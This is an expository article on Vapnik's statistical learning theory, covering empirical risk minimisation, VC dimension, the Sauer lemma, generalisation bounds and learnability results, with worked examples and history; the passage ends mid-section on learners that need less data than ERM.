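# Statistical learning theory: Vapnik's account of learning as choice from a set of functions

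## The learning problem as Vapnik states it

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule found in a limited number of examples will also hold for other cases. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began it in Moscow in the 1960s while working on machines that recognise patterns. They described learning as using examples to choose a function from a set fixed in advance, where each function is one possible way of turning an input into an answer. The theory gives conditions, which depend on how rich the set is, under which a finite number of examples is enough to choose well. Few researchers worked on it for its first three decades. Interest grew sharply in the 1990s, when support vector machines, a classification method that Vapnik and his colleagues built on the theory, did well on practical problems.

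### Generator, supervisor, machine

Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, describes the learning problem in three parts. A generator draws inputs x independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A supervisor returns an output y for each input according to a conditional distribution P(y|x), which is also fixed and unknown. A learning machine can implement a given set of functions. Learning means choosing from that set the function that best predicts the supervisor's response.

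In a spam filter, the generator is the stream of incoming mail, the supervisor is the person who marks messages as spam or not, and the machine is a program with adjustable settings. Each setting gives one function f. The function class F is the set of all these functions, and it is fixed before the first message arrives.

The supervisor in this model may give different labels to the same input. Vapnik uses a conditional distribution to cover both noisy labels and the simpler case in which y is a fixed function of x. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives two reasons why labels vary for the same input. People make mistakes, and sometimes mark an honest message as spam. Classes can also overlap. If 60 per cent of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, anyone guessing sex from height alone will be wrong about at least 40 per cent of people of that height, however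 many examples they have studied.

### Risk and empirical risk

To say which function predicts best, one needs a price for each mistake. A loss function L(y, f(x)) gives the cost of answering f(x) when the supervisor's output is y. For classification the simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a function is its average loss over everything the generator and supervisor might produce:

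R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))]

With 0-1 loss, R(f) is the probability that f gets a new case wrong. The learner wants the f in F with the smallest risk and cannot compute the risk of any of them, because the average runs over the unknown distribution. What it has is a training sample of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and from these it can compute the empirical risk, the average loss on the sample:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

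With 0-1 loss, the empirical risk is the share of training cases that f gets wrong. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the principle of choosing the function in F with the smallest empirical risk.

Classical statisticians had been using the principle under other names. If y is a real number and the loss is the squared error (y − f(x))², ERM is the method of least squares. If the task is to estimate a probability density p, and the loss is −ln p(x), ERM is maximum likelihood. Vapnik put the three problems under one heading so that any theorem about ERM would also apply to the older methods.

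The theory connects the sample to future cases by assuming that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case, in training and in use, comes separately from the same distribution. It assumes nothing about the distribution itself, whereas a classical statistician would usually assume that it belongs to a known family. The i.i.d. assumption is still strong. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think it safe for handwritten digits, where a training collection holds many people's writing. It fails badly in drug discovery, where testing is expensive and chemists test only a few carefully selected compounds, which do not represent the rest. It also fails when the distribution changes over time, as when spammers change their wording after a filter goes into service.

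### A worked example

Suppose the input x can be 1, 2 or 3, and the label is 0 or 1. The generator produces 1 with probability 0.5, 2 with probability 0.3 and 3 with probability 0.2. The supervisor gives the label 1 with probability 0.1 when x = 1, 0.8 when x = 2 and 0.3 when x = 3.

Somebody who knew all these numbers would answer with the likelier label at each input: 0 at x = 1, 1 at x = 2, 0 at x = 3. Statisticians call this the Bayes rule, and no rule of any kind has a smaller probability of error. It is still wrong whenever the supervisor gives the less likely label, so its risk is

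0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.17.

If the learner is restricted to threshold rules, which answer 1 from some point upwards and 0 below it, it has four rules to choose from on three inputs. The Bayes rule is not among them, because it answers 1 at x = 2 and 0 again at x = 3. The best threshold rule answers 0, 1, 1. It is wrong 70 per cent of the time at x = 3, and its risk is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.25.

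The learner does not know any of this. Suppose it receives ten cases: five with x = 1, all labelled 0; three with x = 2, labelled 1, 1 and 0; and two with x = 3, both labelled 0. The sample is not unusual. The table gives each rule's risk and its empirical risk on these ten cases.

| Answers at x = 1, 2, 3 | In the threshold class? | Risk | Empirical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | yes | 0.35 | 0.2 |
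| 0, 0, 1 | yes | 0.43 | 0.4 |
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 0 (Bayes rule) | no | 0.17 | 0.1 |

ERM over the threshold rules picks 0, 0, 0, the rule that always answers 0. It makes two mistakes on the sample, against three for the best rule in the class, and its true risk is 0.35. That is 0.18 worse than the Bayes rule, and the excess has two separate causes. Write f_n for the function that the learner picked, f_F for the best function in the class and f* for the Bayes rule. Adding and subtracting R(f_F) gives

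R(f_n) − R(f*) = [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f_F) − R(f*)].

The first bracket is the estimation error, here 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, which arises because the sample led the learner to choose a function worse than the best one in the class. The second is the approximation error, 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.08, which arises because no function in the class is as good as the Bayes rule.

More data reduces only the estimation error. The rule that always answers 0 beats the best threshold rule on the training cases in about a quarter of samples of ten, about 7 per cent of samples of a hundred, and practically no samples of a thousand, so the estimation error shrinks towards zero. The approximation error stays at 0.08 for any n, and only a different class of functions can reduce it.

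One remedy is to let the learner choose among all eight possible rules. ERM then picks the majority label at each input, which on these ten cases is exactly the Bayes rule. The large class does little harm here because there are only three inputs. With a thousand possible inputs and the same ten cases, the class of all rules contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, and at least 990 inputs never appear in the sample. Rules that agree on the ten cases have the same empirical risk however they differ elsewhere, so ERM gives no basis for choosing among them. The approximation error is zero, but the estimation error can be very large.

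A perfect score on the training sample does not guarantee a low risk either. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9 everywhere. Always answering 1 gives the Bayes risk, 0.1. A learner that copies the label of the nearest training case has zero empirical risk, since each training case is its own nearest neighbour. On a new case it errs whenever the copied label and the true one differ, which happens with probability about 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and this does not fall as n grows. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that the risk approaches the Bayes risk for every distribution if the learner instead takes a majority vote among the k nearest cases, and k grows with n but more slowly than n. His result concerns the limit and gives no figure for any particular n.

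Vapnik aims for a risk close to that of f_F, the best function in the given class, which is a more modest target than the Bayes rule. In his lecture slides *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, he calls this aim imitation and the older aim of statistics identification. Identification means recovering the function that generated the data, or its parameters, to within some ε, while imitation requires only R(f_n) − R(f_F) ≤ ε. In the three-input example, identifying the supervisor means finding the numbers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. Imitating the supervisor as well as any rule can means finding only which side of one half each number lies on, which takes much less data.

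The split into two errors leaves out the difficulty of finding the function with the smallest empirical risk. With four threshold rules, one can try them all. With a neural network, as Vapnik noted in 1999, the search may stop at a local minimum far from the best one. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with separating these problems, so that an argument that a machine learns now has one part about approximation, one about estimation and one about computation.

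### Three meanings of "admissible"

Both errors depend on F, and the three-part model takes F as given. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Vapnik's book on the theory, objected that a general theory of learning would have to deal with computational tractability and the choice of the class of admissible hypotheses, and that the book left both out. He still thought it an excellent account of one kind of statistical inference. Vapnik has used the word "admissible" in three ways.

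In the plainest use of the term, the admissible functions are those the machine can implement, which are the members of the function class F. Vapnik wrote in 1999 that designing a neural network determines its set of admissible functions. In the lecture slides *Statistical Learning Theory*, which cover the opening of a book by Vapnik, Veganzones (2009) uses the term the same way and states the task as minimising the risk over a given set of admissible functions.

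A sequence of sets of functions, each contained in the next, is called an admissible structure if it meets certain conditions. The most important is that every set in the sequence has a finite VC dimension, a measure of richness equal to the largest number of points that the functions in the set can label in every possible way.

Vapnik's later work gives "admissible" a narrower meaning. His 2020 lecture slides, *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, list the selection of an admissible set among four questions that a complete theory must answer, which partly addresses Shalizi's complaint. His method uses predicates, which are functions φ of the input that the researcher picks. A function f is admissible only if, for each predicate, the average of φ(x)f(x) over the training sample equals the average of φ(x)y. If φ(x) = 1, for example, the predicted probabilities of label 1 must add up to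 the number of 1s in the sample. Other work has adopted this usage, including *Learning using granularity statistical invariants for classification* (2024). This meaning is stricter than the 1999 one, and it also makes the admissible set depend on the sample, because the training labels appear in the equalities, whereas F is fixed before anyone looks at the data.

### Moscow, and a second beginning in 1984

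Vapnik and Chervonenkis met as doctoral students in Aleksandr Lerner's laboratory at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow. Between 1962 and 1964 they invented a method they called the Generalized Portrait, which separated two classes of patterns with a hyperplane. The institute had only analog computers at first, so they calculated the scalar products of the input vectors by hand and entered them by adjusting resistors. Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman (2015) give this account in *Measures of Complexity*, a volume in Chervonenkis's honour, based partly on his own recollections.

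It was unclear why a rule that the method had fitted to the training set without error should make few errors on new data. Mikhail Bongard, who worked on pattern recognition in a Moscow biophysics laboratory, gave them the idea of treating learning as the choice of a decision rule from a set of possible rules, and he may have been the first to put it that way. In 1964, together with L. Dronfort, they published an answer for a set of N rules. If the chosen rule fits all n training cases, its probability of error on new ones is, with high probability, at most about ln N / n. For a thousand rules and 700 cases, the bound is about 1 per cent.

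Other researchers criticised the result as a very special case, since it allowed only a finite number of rules and no training errors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis spent the following years removing both restrictions. They had the main results in 1966 and announced them in 1968 in a three-page note, which Bottou regards as the true beginning of statistical learning theory. They published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971).

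That paper starts from Bernoulli's theorem and does not mention learning machines in its opening pages. By the theorem, the frequency of an event in repeated independent trials approaches the event's probability, but the paper notes that many applications require judging a whole class of events from the same sample. To apply this to learning, take for each f in F the event "f gives the wrong label", which has probability R(f) and frequency R_emp(f) in the sample. Because ERM compares all the functions in F on the same n cases, the frequencies must be close to the probabilities for all of them together, and Bernoulli's theorem guarantees this only for one event at a time.

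In 1974 Vapnik and Chervonenkis collected their results in a Russian book, *Theory of Pattern Recognition*. Vapnik moved to AT&T Bell Laboratories in the United States in 1990, and most English-speaking readers know the theory from his books of 1995 and 1998. The 1998 book contains the proofs. The 1995 book opens with *Setting of the Learning Problem*, which defines learning as finding a desired dependence from a limited number of observations (Vapnik, 1995).

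By then computer scientists had their own model. *On Learning with LAD* (2023) recounts that Leslie Valiant proposed probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. *Dot products in 𝔽_q³ and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension* (2022) restates a common textbook definition for a problem in finite geometry. Under that definition, a class is learnable if, for every choice of tolerances ε and δ, there is a sample size beyond which, whatever the distribution of the inputs, the learner returns a rule with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Valiant also required the learner to finish in a feasible number of steps, a requirement absent from Vapnik's three-part model.

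This form of the definition assumes that some function in the class labels every case correctly. The Bayes risk and the approximation error are then both zero, and any remaining error is estimation error. Vapnik's statement of the problem allows for noisy labels and for a class that lacks the right function. The 1964 theorem, whose rule fits every training case, is closer to Valiant's setting. Vovk and colleagues note that the theorem's proof already used the PAC idea, twenty years before Valiant's paper.

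## When low training error means low true error

The 1964 theorem links a perfect score on the sample to a small probability of error, but only when the list of rules is finite. Without some such limit, a learner can score perfectly on the sample and still not learn to predict new cases. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 0 below one half and 1 from one half upwards. The learner stores its n training cases, returns the stored label for any input it has stored, and answers 1 for every other input. Its empirical risk is zero. But a new input almost never matches a stored one, so the learner answers 1 nearly every time and gets nearly every input below one half wrong. Its risk is 1/2 however large n becomes, no better than tossing a coin.

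This learner follows the ERM principle because its empirical risk is zero, the lowest possible value. The problem is the function class, which contains, for every possible sample, a function that reproduces that sample's labels but is unrelated to the truth elsewhere.

### One function and many

For a single function f, fixed in advance, the sample is a good guide. The losses of f on the training cases are independent draws with mean R(f), so by the law of large numbers their average, R_emp(f), approaches R(f). Hoeffding's inequality (1963) gives the speed. For losses between 0 and 1,

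P(|R_emp(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With 1,000 cases, the empirical risk of f misses its risk by 0.05 or more with probability at most 0.013.

The inequality holds only if the choice of f does not depend on the sample. A learner breaks this condition because it picks f for doing well on that sample. Suppose 1,000 people each guess the results of ten tosses of a coin. Any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one person does is about 62 per cent. That person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the eleventh toss correctly. The memorising learner is an extreme case. Its function makes no errors on the first sample only because the learner built it from those cases. On a second sample, the function would err on about half the cases, as the law of large numbers predicts.

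Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi explain in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that each function has a small set of bad samples, on which its empirical risk is misleading, and that this set differs from function to function. A sample is unlikely to be bad for any one function, but when every function is allowed, each sample is bad for some function. In the example above, the function that gives the correct label on the training inputs and the wrong label everywhere else has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 1.

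ERM therefore needs a stronger law of large numbers, one that holds for all functions in the class at once. This is uniform convergence: for every ε > 0, the probability that

sup |R(f) − R_emp(f)| > ε, taken over all f in F,

goes to zero as n grows. (The supremum, sup, is the largest value, or the limit of the largest values if there is no single largest.) A short calculation shows that this is enough. With f_n for the function that ERM picks and f_F for the best in the class, the estimation error is

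R(f_n) − R(f_F) = [R(f_n) − R_emp(f_n)] + [R_emp(f_n) − R_emp(f_F)] + [R_emp(f_F) − R(f_F)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because f_n has the smallest empirical risk in F. Each of the other two is at most the supremum over F of the gap between risk and empirical risk, so the estimation error is at most twice that supremum.

### A finite class

If F has N functions, uniform convergence follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For each function, the chance that the risk exceeds the empirical risk by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), so the chance that this happens to any of the N functions is at most N e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every f in F:

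R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Choosing among N functions adds the term ln N to the numerator. This term grows slowly, so making the class a thousand times larger adds only about 7. Bousquet and colleagues interpret ln N as the number of bits needed to specify one function in the class, up to a constant factor because bits correspond to logarithms to base 2.

For N = 1,000, n = 700 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.084. The 1964 argument for rules without training errors does much better. A rule with risk ε gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn), and the union bound over N rules then gives

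R(f) ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n,

here 0.014. The gap between the two bounds comes from the amount by which frequencies fluctuate. The error frequency of a rule that is wrong half the time varies by about 1/√n from sample to sample, while that of a rule that is almost never wrong hardly varies at all. Hoeffding's inequality treats every rule as if it had the largest possible variance.

For the four threshold rules of the three-input example, with 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, twice the two-sided version of the bound limits the estimation error to 0.10, but the estimation error is practically always zero. Bousquet and colleagues name two causes of this gap besides the variance. The union bound treats the functions' errors as unrelated, though similar functions fail on similar samples. The supremum covers the worst function in the class, which the learner may never choose.

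### Counting labellings

Most useful classes are infinite, so ln N is infinite too. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of functions with the number of different ways those functions can label a finite set of inputs. For example, a threshold rule on the real line labels each input according to whether it lies above a cut-off. There are infinitely many cut-offs, but they can label n distinct inputs in only n + 1 ways.

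The growth function S(n) is the largest number of labellings that the functions in F produce on any n inputs. It is at most 2^n, the number of ways to label n inputs with zeros and ones. F shatters a set of n inputs if its functions produce all 2^n labellings of that set. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that F shatters, and it is infinite if F shatters sets of every size. For threshold rules d = 1, because no threshold rule gives 1 to the lower of two inputs and 0 to the higher.

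Straight lines in the plane, with label 1 on one side and 0 on the other, shatter any three points that do not lie on one line. A line can separate any one of the points from the other two, or leave all three on the same side, and swapping the labels of the two sides gives the remaining labellings. Lines cannot shatter three points in a row, because no line separates the middle point from the other two. The VC dimension is still at least 3, because the definition requires only that the class shatter some set of three points.

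Lines cannot produce all 16 labellings of four points, wherever the points lie. If the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. A half-plane that contains two points contains the segment between them, so the point where the diagonals cross would have to lie on both sides of the line. That rules out two labellings, one for each way of assigning 0 and 1 to the pairs. If instead one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them, which also rules out two labellings. In both cases, lines produce 14 of the 16. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, and for linear rules on inputs with k coordinates it is k + 1.

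These examples might suggest that d counts adjustable parameters. It does not. Consider the rules that answer 1 where sin(tx) > 0 and 0 elsewhere, with a single parameter t. Bousquet and colleagues leave it to the reader to show that their VC dimension is infinite. One proof uses the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, up to 10^(−n). For any labels y₁, …, yₙ that one likes, set

t = π(1 + Σ (1 − yᵢ)10^i).

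At the j-th input, the terms of the sum with i > j add even multiples of π to tx, which leaves the sine unchanged. The term with i = j adds π exactly when yⱼ = 0, which flips the sign of the sine. The remaining terms add a positive amount smaller than π, so the sine is positive when yⱼ = 1 and negative when yⱼ = 0. For example, t = 101π gives the first three inputs the labels 1, 0 and 1, because the values of tx are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. One parameter is enough to fit any labels on these inputs, so a perfect fit to them is no evidence for the rule.

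### The Sauer lemma

Below the VC dimension the growth function is 2^n. Above it, one might expect anything smaller than 2^n. In fact the growth slows abruptly. By a lemma that Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each proved around 1971 and 1972, a class of finite VC dimension d satisfies

S(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n ≥ d this sum is at most (en/d)^d, a polynomial in n.

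The proof is by induction on the number of points. If we delete the last point from the labellings that F produces on n points, the number of distinct labellings left is at most the bound for n − 1 points and dimension d. Some of these came from two labellings that differed only at the deleted point. If these doubled labellings shattered a set of d points, F would shatter that set and the deleted point, d + 1 points in all, which is impossible because F has dimension d. So the number of doubled labellings is at most the bound for n − 1 points and dimension d − 1. By Pascal's rule, C(n−1, i) + C(n−1, i−1) = C(n, i), the two bounds add up to the bound for n points.

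The table compares the number of labellings from threshold rules, the number from lines on points in general position (no three on one line), and the lemma's limit when d = 3.

| Points n | All labellings, 2^n | Thresholds (d = 1) | Lines in the plane (d = 3) | Sauer limit for d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 92 | 176 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 101 | 9,902 | 166,751 |

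A growth function is thus either 2^n for every n or at most a polynomial. Nothing lies between, such as growth like 2^(√n).

### Comparing the sample with an imaginary one

The count of labellings cannot replace N in the bound for finite classes. Two functions that agree on the training inputs have the same empirical risk, but their risks can differ widely, because R(f) depends on what f does on all inputs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by replacing R(f) with the share of errors on a second sample of n cases from the same distribution. These cases exist only in the proof, so textbooks call them a ghost sample.

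Suppose that on the real sample some function f has R(f) − R_emp(f) ≥ ε. The choice of f depends on the real sample but not on the ghost sample, so f is fixed with respect to the ghost sample and the ordinary law of large numbers applies to it there. By Chebyshev's inequality, if nε² ≥ 2, the error rate of f on the ghost sample is above R(f) − ε/2 with probability at least one half. Its error rate on the ghost sample then exceeds its error rate on the real sample by at least ε/2. So the probability that some f in F has a gap of at least ε between risk and empirical risk is at most twice the probability that some f in F has a gap of at least ε/2 between its error rates on the two samples.

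Only 2n inputs now matter, and on them the functions in F produce at most S(2n) labellings. Take one of these labellings. Case i of the real sample and case i of the ghost sample come from the same distribution, so tossing a coin for each i to decide whether to swap them leaves all probabilities as they were. The gap between the samples becomes an average of n terms with random signs, each between −1 and 1, and by Hoeffding's inequality it reaches ε/2 with probability at most e^(−nε²/8). The union bound over the labellings completes the argument:

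P(some f in F has R(f) − R_emp(f) ≥ ε) ≤ 2 S(2n) e^(−nε²/8).

If F shatters sets of every size, S(2n) = 2^(2n) outgrows the exponential and the right-hand side is useless. If d is finite, S(2n) is at most a polynomial, the exponential wins, and the probability goes to zero for every ε. Solving for ε and putting in the Sauer lemma, one gets, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every f in F,

R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + 2√(2(d ln(2en/d) + ln(2/δ)) / n).

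The bound requires the cases to be i.i.d. but assumes nothing else about their distribution. It applies to whatever function in F a learner returns, even if that function does not minimize the empirical risk.

### Vapnik's bound in numbers

Vapnik's own version is tighter, because he took into account that functions with a small risk fluctuate less. He bounded the gap divided by the square root of the risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

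(R(f) − R_emp(f)) / √R(f) ≤ 2√(D/n), where D = d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ).

This is a quadratic inequality in √R(f), and solving it gives the form in which Catoni, in *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis Bounds*, restates the result from Vapnik's 1998 book:

R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + (2D/n)(1 + √(1 + n R_emp(f)/D)).

For lines in the plane, d = 3. With a training error of 5 per cent, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, ln(2en/d) is 7.50, so D = 22.51 + 4.38 = 26.89. The factor 2D/n is 0.0538 and the last bracket is 2.69. Adding their product, 0.145, to the training error gives a bound of 0.195 on the risk. The table gives the bound for other sample sizes, next to the one from the simpler proof.

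| Sample size n | Bound from the simpler proof | Vapnik's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 1 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

With 100 cases both bounds are vacuous, although a line that misclassifies 5 of them will usually do far better than guessing on new cases. Vapnik's bound falls below 10 per cent with several thousand cases. If the line makes no training errors, the bound is 4D/n, which is 11 per cent at n = 1,000.

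Much of the slack in the bound comes from the proof, and a better proof could remove it without new assumptions. For d = 10, n = 1,000, a training error of 0.20 and δ = 0.01, Vapnik's bound is 0.610, which is worse than guessing. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) proves a bound of 0.421 for the same case by a different method, though this is still about twice the training error.

Another part of the slack comes from covering every distribution, including ones that no application would produce. Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the data at hand instead. Write the two labels as −1 and +1, give the training inputs random labels by tossing a coin for each, find the function in F that agrees with them best, and average the agreement over many rounds of tossing:

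Rad(F) = E[ sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where the σᵢ are the coin tosses and the supremum runs over F. If F shatters the sample, the value is 1. If F contains a single function, it is 0. Bousquet and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + Rad(F) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

A learner can estimate Rad(F) by running ERM on its own sample with random labels. Chaining, a finer way of counting functions, shows that Rad(F) is at most a constant times √(d/n), which removes the factor ln n from the bound on the gap between risk and empirical risk.

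### Vapnik's key theorem

Uniform convergence is sufficient for ERM to work, and Vapnik wanted to know whether it is necessary. A learning method is consistent if the risk of the function it picks approaches the smallest risk in the class as n grows. Vapnik's 1999 overview also requires the smallest empirical risk to approach the same value.

With this definition the answer is no, for a reason that Vapnik regarded as trivial. Suppose that the label is always 1 and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let F contain the function that always outputs 1, together with every function that outputs 0 below one half and anything at all above it. Once a training input falls below one half, the constant function is the only one without training errors, so ERM picks it and is consistent. Uniform convergence still fails, because F also contains a function that outputs 1 on the training inputs above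 one half and 0 everywhere else, which has an empirical risk of about 1/2 and a risk of 1. Lecture slides on Vapnik's book by the Grupo Inteligencia Computacional at the University of the Basque Country describe the general case, in which one function's loss lies below that of all the others. Adding such a function can make ERM consistent for any class, however rich.

*Inductive Principles of the Search for Empirical Dependences* (Vapnik, 1989) therefore uses a stronger concept of consistency, so that the conditions depend only on the set of functions as a whole. Suppose we remove every function with a risk below some number c. ERM is strictly consistent if, for every c that leaves any functions, the smallest empirical risk among those left converges in probability to the smallest risk among them. In the example, with c = 0.9, the smallest remaining risk is 0.9 but the smallest empirical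 risk stays near 1/2, so ERM is not strictly consistent.

The key theorem, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved, states that for bounded losses ERM is strictly consistent if and only if, for every ε > 0,

P( sup (R(f) − R_emp(f)) > ε ) → 0 as n → ∞.

This is one-sided uniform convergence. One side is enough because only functions whose training error is below their true error can mislead a learner that minimizes training error. Vapnik concludes that any analysis of ERM must be a worst-case analysis, because ERM's success depends on the worst function in the class. His 1999 overview omits the word "strictly", as do von Luxburg and Schölkopf. Without it the theorem is false for a given distribution, as the example with the constant function shows.

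### Three conditions on the number of labellings

The key theorem replaces a question about ERM with one about uniform convergence, and gives no way to check the answer. For that Vapnik returned to counting. Let N(x₁, …, xₙ) be the number of labellings that F produces on a particular sample. It varies with the sample, and Vapnik summarises it in three quantities:

- the entropy, H(n) = E[ln N(x₁, …, xₙ)];
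- the annealed entropy, H_ann(n) = ln E[N(x₁, …, xₙ)];
- the logarithm of the growth function, G(n) = ln S(n), which uses the largest value of N in place of an average.

For every n, H(n) ≤ H_ann(n) ≤ G(n). Each quantity gives a condition when one divides it by n and lets n grow.

Empirical risk converges uniformly to risk in both directions, for the distribution at hand, if and only if H(n)/n → 0. This convergence may be arbitrarily slow. A slight modification of the condition covers one-sided convergence. If H_ann(n)/n → 0, convergence is fast, meaning that the probability of an estimation error above ε falls at least as quickly as e^(−cε²n) for some constant c > 0. In 1999 Vapnik listed as open whether this condition is also necessary for fast convergence. ERM is consistent and converges fast for every distribution if and only if G(n)/n → 0. Vapnik and Červonenkis (1981), in *Necessary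 and sufficient conditions for the uniform convergence of empirical means*, treated the convergence of averages instead of frequencies. In that setting, one counts the lists of losses needed to approximate, to within ε, every list that the functions produce on the sample.

The entropy per example, H(n)/n, can go to zero when the growth function per example, G(n)/n, does not. Let F be the class of all functions on the numbers between 0 and 1. If the generator produces only three different inputs, as in the earlier worked example, F has at most eight labellings on any sample, so H(n) never exceeds ln 8 and ERM works. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, all n inputs differ, F produces 2^n labellings, and H(n)/n stays at ln 2, which is the case where the memorising learner failed. G(n) is computed for the worst-case sample, so G(n)/n = ln 2 for this class whatever the distribution.

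By the Sauer lemma, G(n)/n → 0 exactly when the VC dimension is finite. For two-class problems with 0-1 loss, this leads to what textbooks call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that a class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and that both are equivalent to learnability. "Learnable" has the PAC meaning here, except that the class need not contain a perfect function, and the learner has to come within ε of the best risk in the class. These conditions are also equivalent to ERM being such a learner.

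In a two-class problem with 0-1 loss, the word "strictly" is unnecessary in this theorem. No function beats the others for every distribution, because flipping all the labels turns the best function into the worst.

The theorem implies that no learner of any kind succeeds if d is infinite. For every n, the class then shatters some set of 2n points. If the probability is spread evenly over these points and their labels are chosen by tossing coins, some function in F has zero risk. But n training cases give no information about the labels of at least half of the points. Any learner errs on half of those on average, so its average risk is at least 1/4. This is a case of the no-free-lunch theorem. When d is finite, the same kind of argument gives a minimum number of cases. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) derived lower bounds of this kind on the error of any learning rule in terms of the VC dimension,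 both for classes that contain a perfect function and for classes that do not.

### Learning without uniform convergence

The equivalence holds for two labels and, with a suitable generalisation of the VC dimension, for any finite number of labels. It fails with infinitely many labels, as Amit Daniely and colleagues showed with an example in 2011. Each function in the class corresponds to a set A of inputs. It labels every input in A with the name of the set, "A", and every other input with a star. A single label other than a star identifies the function. A learner that predicts a star until it sees such a label can have true error above ε only if A has probability above ε and no training input fell into it, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. So about ln(1/δ)/ε cases are enough, for any A and any distribution.

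A different ERM learner on the same class never learns. Suppose the true set is empty, so every label is a star, and single inputs have probability zero. The learner picks the set of all inputs it has not seen, which fits the sample perfectly but is wrong on practically every new case. The class is still learnable, because the other ERM learner succeeds with it, but uniform convergence does not hold. In 2022 Nataly Brukhim and colleagues proved that a different quantity, the DS dimension, determines which classes with many labels are learnable.

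The theorem also does not fully carry over to problems with a continuous loss. The general learning setting does not divide data into inputs and labels. Instead, the learner picks a point w, each case assigns a loss to every w, and the aim is a small average loss. Least-squares fitting is an example. *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (2013) describes a construction of Vapnik's in this setting where ERM learns even though the class of losses has infinite VC dimension. Vapnik considered such cases trivial and excluded them by requiring strict consistency.

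*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* argues that this requirement also excludes nontrivial learning problems. Its examples, which also appear in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012), involve convex losses. In one, the learner chooses a vector w of length at most 1 with infinitely many coordinates. Each case switches off every coordinate independently with probability one half, and the loss is the length of what is left of w. The best choice is w = 0, with zero loss. After n cases, infinitely many coordinates have been off every time. The vector of length 1 along one of them has an empirical risk of 0 but a risk of 1/2, so uniform convergence fails for every n, and an ERM learner may return this vector.

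If a small multiple of the squared length of w is added to the loss, ERM learns even though uniform convergence still fails. The vector along the unseen coordinate still has a risk far above its empirical risk, but it no longer has the smallest empirical risk. ERM also learns in versions where the cases carry random data points and w = 0 is not the answer, so its success does not depend on one function that beats all the others.

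In this setting, stability replaces uniform convergence. A learning rule is stable if replacing one training case changes the loss of its output very little. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* shows that every learnable problem in the general setting has a stable learning rule that nearly minimises the empirical risk, including problems on which ERM itself fails. The analysis therefore focuses on the learning rule rather than the class of functions. Vapnik's theory for two labels can ignore the rule because any rule that minimises empirical risk will do.

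### Learners that need less data than ERM

Even for two labels and a finite VC dimension, the theorem leaves room between "ERM learns" and "ERM learns as fast as anything can". The gap appears when the class contains a function that labels every case correctly. The best possible guarantee for a learner is then an error of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / n,

while the guarantee for ERM in general contains d ln(n/d) in place of d.

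The extra logarithm is necessary, because some ERM learners do have errors of that order. Consider the class of functions that answer 1 on at most d inputs and 0 everywhere else, which has VC dimension d. Suppose the true label is always 0 and there are k equally likely inputs. An ERM learner may answer 1 on d inputs it has not seen, if that many exist, and its error is then d/k. For n training cases, this error is largest when k is as small as it can be while still leaving about d inputs unseen. That k is of order n/ln(n/d), so the error is of order d ln(n/d)/n. For example, with d = 1, n = 1,000 and k = 190, some input remains unseen in about 62 per cent of samples, and the learner's error in those samples is 1/190, about five times 1/n.

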